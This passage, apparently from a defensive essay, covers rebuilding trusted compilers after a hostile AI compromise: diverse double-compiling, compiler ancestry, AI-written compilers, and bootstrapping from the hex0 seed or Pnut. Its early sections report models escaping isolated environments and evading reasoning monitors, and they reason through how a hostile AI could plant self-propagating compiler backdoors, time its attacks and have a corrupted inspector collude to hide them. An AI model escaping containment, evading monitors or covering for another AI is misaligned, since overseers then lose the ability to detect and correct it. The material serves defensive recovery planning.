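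Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, in an earlier escape, OpenAI's models left an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in a package registry proxy, a program that fetches and stores software packages for other machines. Many build systems depend on this kind of software, and an attacker who controlled such a proxy could also change the packages that the machines behind it receive.

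In both incidents the barrier was software that let some traffic through and blocked the rest. Neither shows that an AI can reach a computer with no network connection. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same distinction, because its frontier training now runs without live internet access. A recovery team that filters its connections would rely on the sort of barrier that failed. A team with no connections still has to worry about the disks people carry in and the machines themselves.

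Expert teams also make mistakes when they set up isolated systems. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The finished network still contained the error that gave the models extra access. People rebuilding in a hurry, with less expertise and much more at stake, would probably make more errors.

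### Why an AI might choose an easier attack

A hostile AI might not need to attack compilers at all. Shai-Hulud used stolen login tokens to reach hundreds of packages, and current models can find new ways into systems that people have tried hard to secure. OpenAI reports that Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user's account to full control. It also escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

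An AI with this ability could return to a rebuilt system through flaws that were already in the clean source, even if people had spent months proving that their compilers were sound. This is a serious objection to basing a recovery plan mainly on compilers. If the AI is still running and can reach the new systems, finding and fixing ordinary flaws may deserve more effort than DDC.

The objection is weaker if people have stopped the AI or cut it off, because a payload can act on its own, while a flaw in a program does nothing until somebody exploits it. The payload might disable equipment on a certain date, open connections that people believed they had closed, or restart a stored copy of the AI, as in the scenario Gruetzemacher describes. Corrupting compilers therefore makes most sense for an AI that expects people to shut it down and rebuild, and prepares while it still has access. None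 of the evidence from 2026 shows a model planning that far ahead. The agents in AISI's incident were trying to finish a task, and their preparations for other agents served that task.

Preparing on a large scale also increases the chance of discovery. If each of 20 corrupted compilers has a 3 per cent chance of being found out, and the chances are independent, the chance that somebody finds at least one is 46 per cent:

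1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46

Finding one backdoored compiler could expose the others, because people would then know what to look for. An AI that depends on remaining unsuspected has good reason to corrupt few compilers or none. Once it has acted openly, people already know it is hostile, so it would lose only the backdoor if they found it. The most dangerous period for the compilers may therefore come late, when the AI has wide access and no longer needs to hide its intentions. This makes the copies that people put out of its reach before then more valuable.

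Defenders can choose or write the checking compiler after the attack, and this advantage also holds up well against an AI that has stopped running. The OCaml project Camlboot took about two person-months, and a recovering country could supply that much labour many times over. An AI that is still active has to find out that the new compiler exists and corrupt it, or the machine that runs it, before the test. People would lose much of the advantage if they asked an AI system to write the compiler for them and did not read the whole result.

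### Using AI to inspect executables

Wheeler's objections to automating the inspection of executables date from 2009. The methods he surveys look for signs that an attacker can learn to avoid, such as stored text resembling a password, network functions in a program that doesn't need a network, or date checks that might trigger a delayed attack.

AI systems can now do some of the work of an expert who reads machine code. AISI's April 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, included a reverse-engineering task, in which the model had to work out what a program does without its source. Digital Today reports that the model finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, and that AISI estimated a human expert might need about 12 hours. However, the task had a definite answer that the model could check. A search for a backdoor has no such end point, because the backdoor may not exist, and if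 it does, its author may have designed it to look like normal compiler code. The model's speed on the AISI task therefore does not measure how many backdoors it would miss.

Even an imperfect AI inspector could save a recovery team a lot of time. If five of 1,000 executables were corrupted, an honest AI that flagged 90 per cent of the corrupted files and 5 per cent of the clean ones would flag about 54 files, four or five of which would contain a backdoor. At 12 hours per file, experts would need about 650 hours to check the flagged files, compared with 12,000 for the whole collection. These rates are invented, and a team would have to measure the real ones on its own kind of software.

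The arithmetic changes if the inspector might be on the attacker's side. It could be a copy of the hostile AI, a model that the AI tampered with, or a sound model running on corrupted software. Say that people give a compiler a 50 per cent chance of being corrupted, that an honest inspector misses one backdoor in ten, and that it never flags a clean compiler. If the inspector reports nothing, the chance of corruption falls to 9 per cent. Now add a 30 per cent chance that, if the compiler is corrupted, the inspector is too and will cover for it. The chance that a corrupted compiler passes is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37, and a clean report lowers the chance of corruption only to 27 per cent:

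0.5 × 0.37 / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.27

A more skilful inspector would hardly help. Even if it never missed a backdoor when honest, the figure would still be 23 per cent, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether it is loyal.

People could plant backdoors among the files to test whether the inspector reports them. This measures its skill, but a hostile inspector could report every planted backdoor and omit the one it was protecting. Reading the inspector's written reasoning might not expose this, because OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade reasoning monitors when testers instructed them to. Using several models from different companies makes a shared loyalty less likely, but the agents in AISI's incident cooperated using only public messages, so the inspectors would need to have no way to communicate with one another.

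An older model stored before the compromise is a better candidate, since GPT-5.5 was already useful at this work in April 2026. But running a large model takes specialised processors, as well as drivers and a lot of other software that somebody has to compile. A team that used the model to check one compiler would have to trust all of this, which is much more than DDC requires.

A suspect AI is most useful for findings that people can confirm without trusting it. If it claims that certain instructions in a compiler insert code into the login program, an expert can read those instructions to check. If it explains why a DDC test produced a mismatch, the team can correct the cause it names and run the test again on an isolated machine. Wheeler spent a long time tracing the mismatches in tcc and GCC, and this sort of help might have saved him most of that time. The team would still have to read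 any source change the AI proposed, since a change that makes two files match could also put the same backdoor in both.

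## What makes two compilers independent

A match in DDC is convincing only if the checking compiler is unlikely to carry the same attack as the compiler under test. A mathematical proof that the checker's executable is correct could give that confidence, but Wheeler notes that such proofs are difficult for the compilers industry typically uses. Another option is to run DDC on the checker, but that requires another checker, which needs checking in turn, until the chain either stops at an unchecked compiler or returns to one already used.

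Wheeler recommends using a checker that differs from the compiler under test in ways that make a shared attack unlikely. Two compilers have independent origins if they come from authors, ancestor compilers and machines that one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted in the same way. Independence therefore depends on the attacker. Compilers from two rival companies are independent with respect to a dishonest employee at one of them, but perhaps not with respect to a hostile AI that has broken into both.

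### Four kinds of diversity

Wheeler describes diversity in implementation, time, environment and source text.

A checker with a different implementation shares little or no code with the compiler under test, and ideally their source code has no common ancestor. An attack written for one compiler's internal structure will seldom work in the other, so the attacker has to write a second version with the same effect. But separate source code does not help if one compiler built the other. Wheeler therefore prefers a checker that no version of the compiler under test or its parent has ever compiled, even when the checker was new. Otherwise the compiler under test could have added code to the checker that recognises s_A and restores the attack.

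He considers this difficult because it would usually have to happen very early in the checker's life, when an attacker may not know the checker exists. The routines that read and write files would be an obvious hiding place, but programmers are more likely to examine the machine code of those routines, for example to make them faster. An AI might have more opportunities than he suggests. Linux distributions regularly recompile their packages, including their compilers, so a corrupted GCC could alter another compiler long after that compiler's first release.

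Diversity in time means using a checker much older than the compiler under test. If testers use a compiler from 1995 to check one from 2026, nobody in 1995 could have written a trigger for source code that did not yet exist. If the testers swap the two, the 2026 compiler could contain triggers for every compiler published in the previous thirty years. The reverse test is therefore weaker evidence, but it still adds some confidence because an attacker must have corrupted both compilers to pass it.

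Wheeler mentions one way around this, in which an attacker could write the newer compiler's source to match a trigger already present in the older one. The attacker would need control over the new source and detailed knowledge of the old attack, and the old payload would have to work in the new compiler. An old release of the same compiler is a weaker checker than an unrelated compiler because both releases may descend from the same corrupted ancestor.

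An old compiler is useful as a checker only if people can prove that the file is old and if it can compile the new source. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8, released in 2013, so a C compiler from 1995 cannot build a newer version directly. Testers could use the old compiler to build an earlier GCC, written in C, and then use that to build later versions in sequence. The whole chain would then serve as the trusted compiler, T, and people would have to review the source of every version in it.

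The environment is everything that supports the compiler, including the processor, operating system and libraries. Running the check in a different environment defeats attacks hidden in the original operating system or linker and attacks that run only on a particular processor. This does not work if both environments contain the corrupted part. The three Linux distributions in the Mes trial, for instance, shared a kernel and a C library.

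An emulator, which imitates one computer on another, provides part of the benefit. Virtually Fun's *Building and using GCC 0.9 aka the first public version* (2016) shows the first public GCC running on an emulated VAX, a computer from the late 1970s, so testers don't always need the original hardware. The emulator or the machine running it may be corrupted, but an attacker would struggle to prepare for an emulator written specially for the test.

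The last kind of diversity is in the checker's input text. Before the first compilation, people or a program can rename the variables in s_P, rearrange its functions or even translate it into another language. This blocks triggers that depend on particular wording. Because the rewritten source still describes the same compiler, stage1 should behave as before and can compile the original s_A for the comparison.

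A more drastic method is to make s_P do something extra and discard the result. Wheeler's example is inserting a text formatter, so that the program produces formatted text as well as an executable. This could disrupt the payload as well as the trigger.

Rewriting fails if the changes are too small or if the trigger responds to what the code does instead of how it looks. The team also has to trust the program that does the rewriting, since it could insert its own attack.

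### Where real compilers come from

People usually know much more about the history of a compiler's source code than about the history of its executables. Richard Stallman, who started the GNU project in 1984, first asked the Free University Compiler Kit's author in Amsterdam whether GNU could use it. According to the GCC project's history, the author replied derisively that the university was free but the compiler was not. Stallman then tried to adapt Pastel, a compiler from Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, but it needed many megabytes of stack memory and the available Unix system allowed only 64 kilobytes. He then wrote a new compiler, GCC, keeping only the C front end he had added to Pastel.

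When Stallman released GCC in March 1987, it could compile itself. Some other compiler must have built it before that, but neither his announcement nor the project's history identifies it. Virtually Fun's *25 years of GCC!* (2012) reports that a release from May 1988 still relied on each machine's own assembler and linker. Other suppliers' tools therefore helped produce the earliest GCC executables, and those tools may have differed between makes of computer.

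Compilers with different names can also share source code. By 1997 several groups were maintaining their own versions of GCC, and some combined their work in a project called EGCS. In April 1999 EGCS became the official GCC. An archive that contains both GCC and EGCS has two closely related compilers.

Clang and GCC have separate source code, although Clang's creator says in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) that he learned from GCC while building it. Learning from another compiler's design does not copy a backdoor that exists only in that compiler's executable. But Clang is written in C++, so an existing C++ compiler had to compile it first, and that compiler could have inserted a backdoor.

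The table shows how much is known about six compilers. "Not established" marks a gap that the developers' own records might fill.

| Compiler | Origin of the source code | Ancestor executables |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | Stallman, with later contributions from several forks | an unidentified C compiler, and other suppliers' assemblers and linkers |
| Clang | Lattner and others, separately from GCC | probably GCC at first; not established |
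| tcc | Bellard, from a contest entry | GCC 3.4.3, for the copy that Wheeler tested |
| Intel's icc | Intel, as a proprietary product | not established |
| Microsoft's C compiler | Microsoft's own since 1985; before that, a relabelled version of Lattice C | not established |
| Amsterdam Compiler Kit (the Free University's kit) | the Free University | probably a Unix C compiler; not established |

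Among the entries, tcc is the clearest case of a compiler that has different authors and source code from GCC but descends from a GCC executable. Icc is harder to judge because Wheeler's reasons for thinking it separate from GCC concern its source code and the organisation behind it, not which compiler Intel used to build it. Intel has since replaced icc with a compiler based on LLVM, which Clang also uses, so a new archive containing Clang and Intel's current compiler would have much of the same source code twice.

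Recent ancestors matter more than distant ones in a recovery from a hostile AI. An AI that first appeared in the 2020s cannot have altered the compiler that built GCC in 1987, although a human attacker could have. The AI could have altered any compiler on a machine it later reached. Suppose people archive ten compilers from one Linux distribution, which built them all with the same GCC, assembler and linker. Even if ten different groups wrote the compilers, one corrupted tool could have put a backdoor into all of them, much as happened in the NixOS experiment.

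### How a shared ancestor changes the odds

Suppose a recovery team is testing a corrupted compiler and has ten other archived compilers to use as checkers. Six of the ten carry the same attack, but the team does not know which. It picks some at random and runs DDC with each. One clean checker is enough to produce a mismatch, so the team misses the attack only if every checker it picks is corrupted.

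There are 120 ways to choose three compilers from ten, and 20 of them contain only corrupted compilers. For five compilers, the figures are 252 and 6:

three checkers: 20/120 ≈ 17%

five checkers: 6/252 ≈ 2.4%

With seven checkers the risk is zero, because only six are corrupted. Running more tests therefore looks like an excellent defence.

Now add a 20 per cent chance that a shared ancestor corrupted all ten compilers in the same way. In that case every checker fails, however many the team uses. In the other 80 per cent of cases, the earlier figures apply:

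three checkers: 0.2 + 0.8 × 20/120 ≈ 33%

five checkers: 0.2 + 0.8 × 6/252 ≈ 22%

all ten checkers: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 20%

Using more of the same ten compilers, or more copies of them, cannot push the risk below 20 per cent. All the inputs are invented, and a real team would have trouble estimating the chance that a common ancestor was corrupted.

One compiler from outside the family would help much more. If it has a 10 per cent chance of carrying the same attack, independently of the others, adding it to the original three lowers the risk from 33 per cent to about 3 per cent. Even with a 50 per cent chance, the risk would fall to 17 per cent, lower than with all ten related compilers. A team with limited time should therefore look for one unrelated compiler before it tests more related ones.

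### Separate programmers, similar mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and if their outputs differ, the system uses the majority answer. This greatly reduces failures if the versions fail independently, and engineers once hoped that separately written programs would.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program that interpreted radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Before entering the experiment, each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out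 the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed together. The students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem they had found hardest. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

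Wheeler discussed the experiment in his dissertation after a committee member asked how DDC differed from N-version programming. He argues that the result does not undermine DDC. The students were all trying to write the same program, and some made the same mistakes. DDC looks for a compiler designed to do something different from what its source specifies. A self-copying backdoor takes skilled, deliberate programming, so two compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same one by accident. The students' programs also had to agree on a million inputs, whereas in DDC only the compilation of s_P and s_A matters.

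Wheeler concedes one exception, which is that DDC will not detect an error if two compilers accidentally mistranslate the same source in the same way. The experiment suggests that this is somewhat more likely than independence would predict. He still expects such errors to be rare, because mature compilers pass large test suites and usually compile themselves as one of the tests. In any case, DDC is meant to find attacks, not to prove that a compiler has no defects.

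The argument is convincing for accidents but does not cover coordinated corruption. It rules out a deliberate attack in the checking compiler by definition, because a trusted compiler is one that people have good reason to think contains none, and a recovery team has to find that reason. If one attacker has altered both compilers, their failures can be perfectly correlated, even if their original authors worked separately. The small number of inputs then helps the attacker, because the two compilers have to agree only on the source files used in the test and can translate everything else correctly.

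The experiment also suggests how an attacker might reach several compilers at once. Organisations that have never worked together may still use the same operating systems, version-control software and build services, and configure them in similar ways. An AI that found a flaw in one of these could use it to enter several organisations. Using compilers from separate organisations therefore gives less protection than it seems to if those organisations rely on the same tools.

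### Compilers written by AI

An obvious way to get more diversity is to have AI systems write new compilers. Early in 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database, and passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites.

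Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler's output was less efficient than GCC's with none, but this would hardly matter in a DDC checker. Carlini's list of successful programs does not include GCC, so a team would first have to find out whether the compiler could build the one they wanted to check. More capable models have appeared since, and the cost is no longer much of an obstacle.

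The Claude compiler's source code was new, but the compiler still depended on existing ones. It had no assembler or linker reliable enough for the demonstration, so Carlini used GCC's. It also called GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because the code it generated itself was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The source is in Rust, so it had to be built with the Rust compiler, whose standard version uses LLVM. A backdoor in any of these tools could have reached the finished compiler or the programs it produced.

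GCC also helped the agents find bugs. They all kept getting stuck on the same fault in the Linux kernel, so Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled. This use of GCC is less worrying than the others because it wouldn't put any of GCC's code into the new compiler. Even a corrupted GCC could help locate ordinary bugs, since it would compile nearly all of the kernel correctly.

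The source code was not completely new either. Lattner examined the project and concluded that Claude had "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust, because both were in its training data. The agents had no internet access, and Carlini calls the result a clean-room implementation, meaning one written without reference to existing code. A translation falls short of Wheeler's ideal of source code with no common ancestor. A backdoor that exists only in GCC's executable would not carry over to the translation, but the new compiler could repeat GCC's mistakes. A trigger designed to match GCC's source might also match a close translation of it.

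Having several AI models write compilers would produce more variety, but probably less than the number of models suggests. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake appeared in all three programming languages. The specification asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

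Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. Of the possible groups, 68 per cent never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve models on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote achieved only 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from one model, the figure was 24 per cent. Choosing a different model helped most, changing the programming language helped only a little, and asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

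Models also tend to make the same mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

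The studies disagree about whether better models make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models did, even when different companies had developed them. In the programs Nogueira and colleagues tested, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. The programming result is more relevant here, although none of these studies tested compilers.

Shared mistakes in AI-written checkers would mostly cause false alarms. If two checkers mistranslate s_P in the same way, they can both lead to the same wrong stage2, which will not match a clean compiler under test. The team might then blame that compiler because two apparently unrelated checkers gave the same result. An accidental mistake is very unlikely to hide a backdoor, whether an AI or a person makes it.

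If a model might deliberately sabotage the compilers it writes as checkers, those compilers are not independent of one another, however different they look. The model could write one in Rust, one in Python and one in Pascal, and make all three insert the same backdoor into the compiler under test. Using models from other companies gives limited protection against this, as it does when inspecting executables.

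People can remove much of this dependence on the model by reading the source it writes. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person would need 500 hours to read the Claude compiler's 100,000 lines. A checker that only has to compile one program could be much smaller. Even if the AI did most of the writing, the team would still have to read all of the source and would need a clean compiler to build it.

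## Building a compiler from a seed small enough to read

A recovery team can also build a checking compiler that doesn't descend from any of the archived ones. The team starts with an executable small enough for a person to check every byte, uses it to build a slightly more capable tool from source, and repeats this with each new tool until it has a modern compiler. Programmers call this bootstrapping.

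A small seed gives an attacker less to alter. Malka and colleagues could spread their implant through NixOS because the build used the seed's altered copy of strip before compiling its own. This attack could not start from a seed without strip. Rewriting the source code, one of Wheeler's ways to disrupt a trigger, would not have stopped the implant, because it edits finished executables without looking at source code.

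The Linux distribution Guix once had a seed of about 250 MiB, which *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) describes as opaque and impossible to audit. Its developers reduced the seed in three stages. The last, in 2023, made a single 357-byte program the starting point. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* reports that more than 22,000 packages are now built from that program.

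### A program of 357 bytes

The program is hex0, from the stage0 project by Jeremiah Orians, the critic of DDC mentioned earlier. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the bytes they stand for. It skips anything between a semicolon or hash sign and the end of the line, so programmers can explain each instruction. Here are three lines of hex0 code, with simplified comments, from live-bootstrap's *parts.rst*, the step-by-step guide of a project that automates the whole route from a tiny seed to a working Linux system:

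```
39D3      ; compare ebx with edx
74 14     ; if they are equal, jump ahead
83EB 02   ; take 2 from ebx
```

Without the comments, these lines are the seven bytes 39 D3 74 14 83 EB 02. Ebx and edx are registers, places where an x86 processor holds numbers. The 14 in the second line is hexadecimal for 20, the length of the jump in bytes.

A C compiler has to choose which instructions to use, but hex0 has no choices to make, because each pair of digits can become only one byte. The text and the executable therefore contain the same information, apart from the comments. Guix's manual gives a command that does the same conversion with two ordinary utilities:

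```
sed 's/[;#].*$//g' hex0_x86.hex0 | xxd -r -p > hex0
```

The first part deletes the comments, and the second turns the digits into bytes. Because of this equivalence, the Guix developers count the 357-byte executable as source code.

Hex0 is also much easier to check than a compiler, because two correct hex0 programs must produce the same file from the same source, while two correct C compilers usually don't. Anyone can test hex0 by comparing its output with that of an unrelated tool. Faase's *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* describes doing this with a program in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. The result was identical to hex0.

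A person could do the comparison by hand in about half an hour, at five seconds for each of the 357 bytes. Understanding the instructions would take longer and require knowing the processor's machine code.

### From bytes to a C compiler

Each program in the chain has to be only good enough to build the next. The main steps in Guix are these:

| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | turns hexadecimal digits into bytes |
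| hex1 | one-letter labels for places in a program, so nobody has to count the length of a jump |
| hex2 | labels of any length, and several sizes of address |
| M0 | names for instructions, which gives a simple assembly language |
| cc_x86 | a compiler for a small part of C, written in M0's assembly language |
| M2-Planet | a compiler for a larger part of C, written in C |
| M1 and related tools | versions of M0 and hex2 written in C, which work for several kinds of processor |
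| GNU Mes | an interpreter for the language Scheme, which runs MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme |
| patched tcc | a fast C compiler that supports most of the language |
| old versions of GCC | a full C compiler, and later a C++ compiler |

The second of the three instructions above shows how the first few tools make programming easier. In the four languages, the same jump looks like this:

```
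hex0:   74 14
hex1:   0F84 %b
hex2:   74 !loop_options_done
M0:     je %loop_options_done
```

In hex0, the programmer has to count the 20 bytes and recount them after inserting another instruction among them. Hex1 calculates the distance to label b but always stores it in four bytes, so the programmer has to use a longer form of the instruction, 0F84. Hex2 allows a descriptive label and the short form. In M0, the programmer defines `je` once as the name for 0F84 and no longer has to remember the number.

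M2-Planet is the only C program that cc_x86 has to compile. M2-Planet then compiles itself, the other tools and the Mes interpreter, which is about 5,000 lines of simple C. In live-bootstrap, this first copy of Mes is slow and has bugs, so the developers use it to build a better one.

MesCC next compiles a modified version of tcc 0.9.26, with 27 patches that let MesCC compile it and help it work in the bootstrap. The new tcc then recompiles itself three times to gain features it first lacks, such as floating-point numbers. Compiling tcc with MesCC is the most delicate step. In June 2026 a developer wrote in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that tcc stretches MesCC to its breaking point. MesCC prints several alarming warnings, but the tcc it produces works well enough to recompile itself.

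### Why GCC 4.7 is a stepping stone

Tcc compiles only C, but building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8. The obvious sources of a C++ compiler, GCC and Clang, are now both written in C++. A team that tried to go straight from tcc to a modern GCC would have to bring in an archived C++ compiler, along with any backdoor it contained.

GCC 4.7 solves this problem because it is written in C but includes a C++ compiler. In live-bootstrap, tcc builds GCC 4.0.4, which rebuilds itself and later compiles GCC 4.7.4. With a few added features, 4.7.4 can build GCC 10.4, which belongs to the last series that 4.7.4's C++ support can compile. GCC 10.4 then builds 13.1.

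Even GCC 4.7.4 has a small circular dependency, because its C++ compiler normally depends on gperf, a utility written in C++. Live-bootstrap's developers removed the dependency on gperf, built the C++ compiler, and then used it to build gperf.

Old compilers may not support newer processors. Guix uses GCC 2.95.3 on the way to 4.9.4, but 2.95.3 cannot produce code for RISC-V, an open processor design. By the time GCC's developers added RISC-V support, building GCC already required a C++ compiler. Ekaitz Zarraga therefore added RISC-V support to GCC 4.6.5, which needs only a C compiler.

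### What the seed leaves out

Guix's bootstrap also runs executable code other than the 357-byte hex0. In Guix's 2023 account, a 25 MiB copy of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, directs the first builds. It is more than 70,000 times the size of hex0, and a copy altered by an attacker could change a file between one step and the next. The developers wanted to remove it but had not yet found a way. In January 2026 Huberdeau, whose shell-based alternative appears below, said in Guix's chat that the distribution's seeds still included a bash executable.

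Hex0 also needs an operating system kernel to start it, open its input file and save its output. An ordinary Linux kernel is a large executable that somebody compiled with GCC or Clang. Live-bootstrap can instead start from builder-hex0, a minimal kernel written in hex0.

The computer boots builder-hex0's tiny first stage from a hard disk. This stage reads the hex0 text of the second stage from the disk, converts it and runs it. The second stage is a kernel with a simple shell, a hex0 compiler and an in-memory file system. It first builds hex0 from its text, then runs every step up to tcc. One version of the kernel was 2,442 lines long, including comments, so someone could read it carefully in a few days.

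Builder-hex0 is too limited to run the whole chain. According to Guix's June logs, it cannot delete or rename files, or run two programs at once. Live-bootstrap therefore uses tcc to compile Fiwix, a kernel modelled on an early version of Linux but much simpler than Linux. Fiwix runs the build until GCC 4.0.4 can compile Linux 4.14, which runs the rest.

Somebody still has to use a working computer to put the hex0 text and the source code on the disk. The live-bootstrap developers call this an unsolved problem. A compromised computer could change the files as it copies them, so a team should prepare the disk on several unrelated machines and check that the contents are identical. The processor and the firmware that starts the computer also remain outside the seed.

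### How far the projects had got by 2026

The early tools in stage0-posix, the collection from which Guix takes hex0, support 32-bit and 64-bit x86, 64-bit ARM and two versions of RISC-V. The later steps support fewer processors, and as of June 2026 only 32-bit x86 had a complete route that started without an existing kernel.

On processors other than x86, the obstacle is the kernel needed midway through the bootstrap. In Guix's logs, a developer who uses the name alganet called it a hard wall for 64-bit ARM and RISC-V. Somebody would have to adapt Fiwix or an old Linux kernel, or write a new kernel, which would itself need auditing. He was working on a RISC-V version of builder-hex0 and expected to spend at least another year on the earliest steps. He noted that a version that can run the stage0 tools might still be unable to build Fiwix. A recovery team that needs this guarantee may therefore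 want to keep some old x86 machines.

A team that accepts an existing Linux kernel has faster options. Faase wrote a replacement for Mes to make the first steps easier to review. It gets from the seed to tcc in under two minutes on x86 and 64-bit ARM, and he was about to add RISC-V support. Shpack, announced in Guix's logs on 13 June, uses his work to reach GCC 4.7, including its C++ compiler, in two and a half minutes on 64-bit x86 and ARM.

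Another developer, aggi, objected that it was misleading to describe shpack as building a Linux environment from a few hundred bytes, because it also needed a running Linux kernel. Shpack's developer acknowledged the dependency and said he had no use for a version without it. He had also included a few C files that a script normally generates. He considered them trivial, but live-bootstrap does not allow such files.

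The longer routes are slower. A full live-bootstrap run took 13 hours, according to figures quoted in Guix's logs in March, and MesCC spent about 10 minutes of that compiling tcc. On an old Core 2 processor under builder-hex0, that step took about half an hour. These times hardly matter to a team that has to build a compiler only once, but they make finding and fixing a fault tedious.

### Starting from a shell script

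Pnut, the compiler in Huberdeau's thesis, starts from the shell, a program that most computers already have. A shell carries out commands that are typed in or stored in a text file called a script. Pnut translates C into scripts that follow POSIX, a standard that specifies, among other things, what a shell must do. Since Pnut is also written in C, it can translate itself into a script, which gives a C compiler that people can read as text and run in any POSIX shell.

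The smallest version of this script had 6,226 lines in release 1.0 and 6,133 in release 1.1. According to Pnut's release notes, someone spent about ten hours comparing every line of the 1.0 script with the original C source, and also reproduced the script on two different machines.

The script cannot compile tcc directly, partly because some features of C have no convenient equivalent in a shell. Pnut's documentation describes four steps:

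1. The script translates pnut-exe, a more capable C compiler, into a second shell script.
2. The second script compiles the source of pnut-exe again, this time into an ordinary executable, which runs much faster.
3. The executable builds a few utilities.
4. It then compiles tcc, which recompiles itself a few times.

Huberdeau lists bash, ksh, dash and zsh as shells that can run the process. The developers recommend the first three because zsh is slower on large programs. In bash or dash, Pnut takes about a minute to compile itself.

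When Huberdeau announced the thesis in February 2026, a Debian developer asked whether Pnut could build tcc, because an open report suggested it couldn't. Huberdeau replied that the report was out of date and that he was packaging the complete route so others could repeat it. Pnut's executables run only on x86 so far. NLnet's *Pnut everywhere* describes a grant to extend Pnut to ARM and RISC-V.

Pnut can also produce a script that contains its C source as comments. Users can extract the source, compile it with the script and confirm that they get the same script back. This is the regeneration check from DDC, and a self-copying backdoor in the shell could pass it. A backdoor in the script itself would be visible to anyone who read it.

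### Whether a shell makes a good seed

In a January discussion in Guix's logs, aggi pointed out that every POSIX shell he knew of was written in C. Such a shell has to be compiled with a C compiler, so using it to build a C compiler is circular. Live-bootstrap avoids this by running commands with kaem, a far simpler program, until it has built the C compiler tcc, and only then building bash.

Huberdeau answered that many people have written shells independently. A team can run the same bootstrap in several of them and compare the results, as in DDC.

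Using several different shells works well if their executables are as independent as their source code. Bash, dash, ksh and zsh have different authors, but if they come from one Linux distribution, the same toolchain may have built all four. A team would do better with shells from unrelated systems, such as an old Debian disk and a commercial Unix machine.

Using an old shell also helps because Pnut first appeared in 2024, and a shell provably older than that cannot contain a trigger written for Pnut's text. It might contain a more general trigger, such as one that fires whenever a script writes an executable file, but an attacker would have had little reason to create one before anyone compiled C in a shell.

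In *The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell*, a NixOS forum thread about the first Pnut paper, one reader compared Pnut with Mes. He thought the shell was a pragmatic choice because people need one to run a build anyway. But he considered Mes just as good and perhaps better, since reviewers can read its source directly, whereas with Pnut they also have to read a translation. He added that Mes may work only with its own Scheme interpreter, in which case Pnut's ability to run in several existing shells would be a real improvement.

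| | Starting from hex0 | Starting from Pnut |
|---|---|---|
| Executable needed at the start | 357 bytes in Guix, plus its driver | a complete shell |
| Kernel | an existing one, or builder-hex0 on 32-bit x86 | an existing one |
| First large piece of code to read | Mes, about 5,000 lines of C, and then MesCC | the script, about 6,100 lines |
| Steps to tcc | about 20 in live-bootstrap | 4 |
| Main protection | people can read the whole seed | an attacker must corrupt several shells alike |
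| Processors | 32-bit x86 for the complete route, more with an existing kernel | x86 |

Pnut is better for a team that is short of time and has several old shells from different sources. If the AI may have reached every machine with a shell on it, using different shells gives little protection, and hex0 is the safer start. The two can also be combined, because M2-Planet can compile pnut-exe. Pnut then replaces Mes, and no existing shell is needed. According to Guix's logs, live-bootstrap had not made this change by March 2026, partly because Mes supports more kinds of processor.

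### Reading the source code

Building from a readable seed prevents old executables from passing a backdoor to new ones, but it does not remove malicious code from the source. People still have to read every program used in the build.

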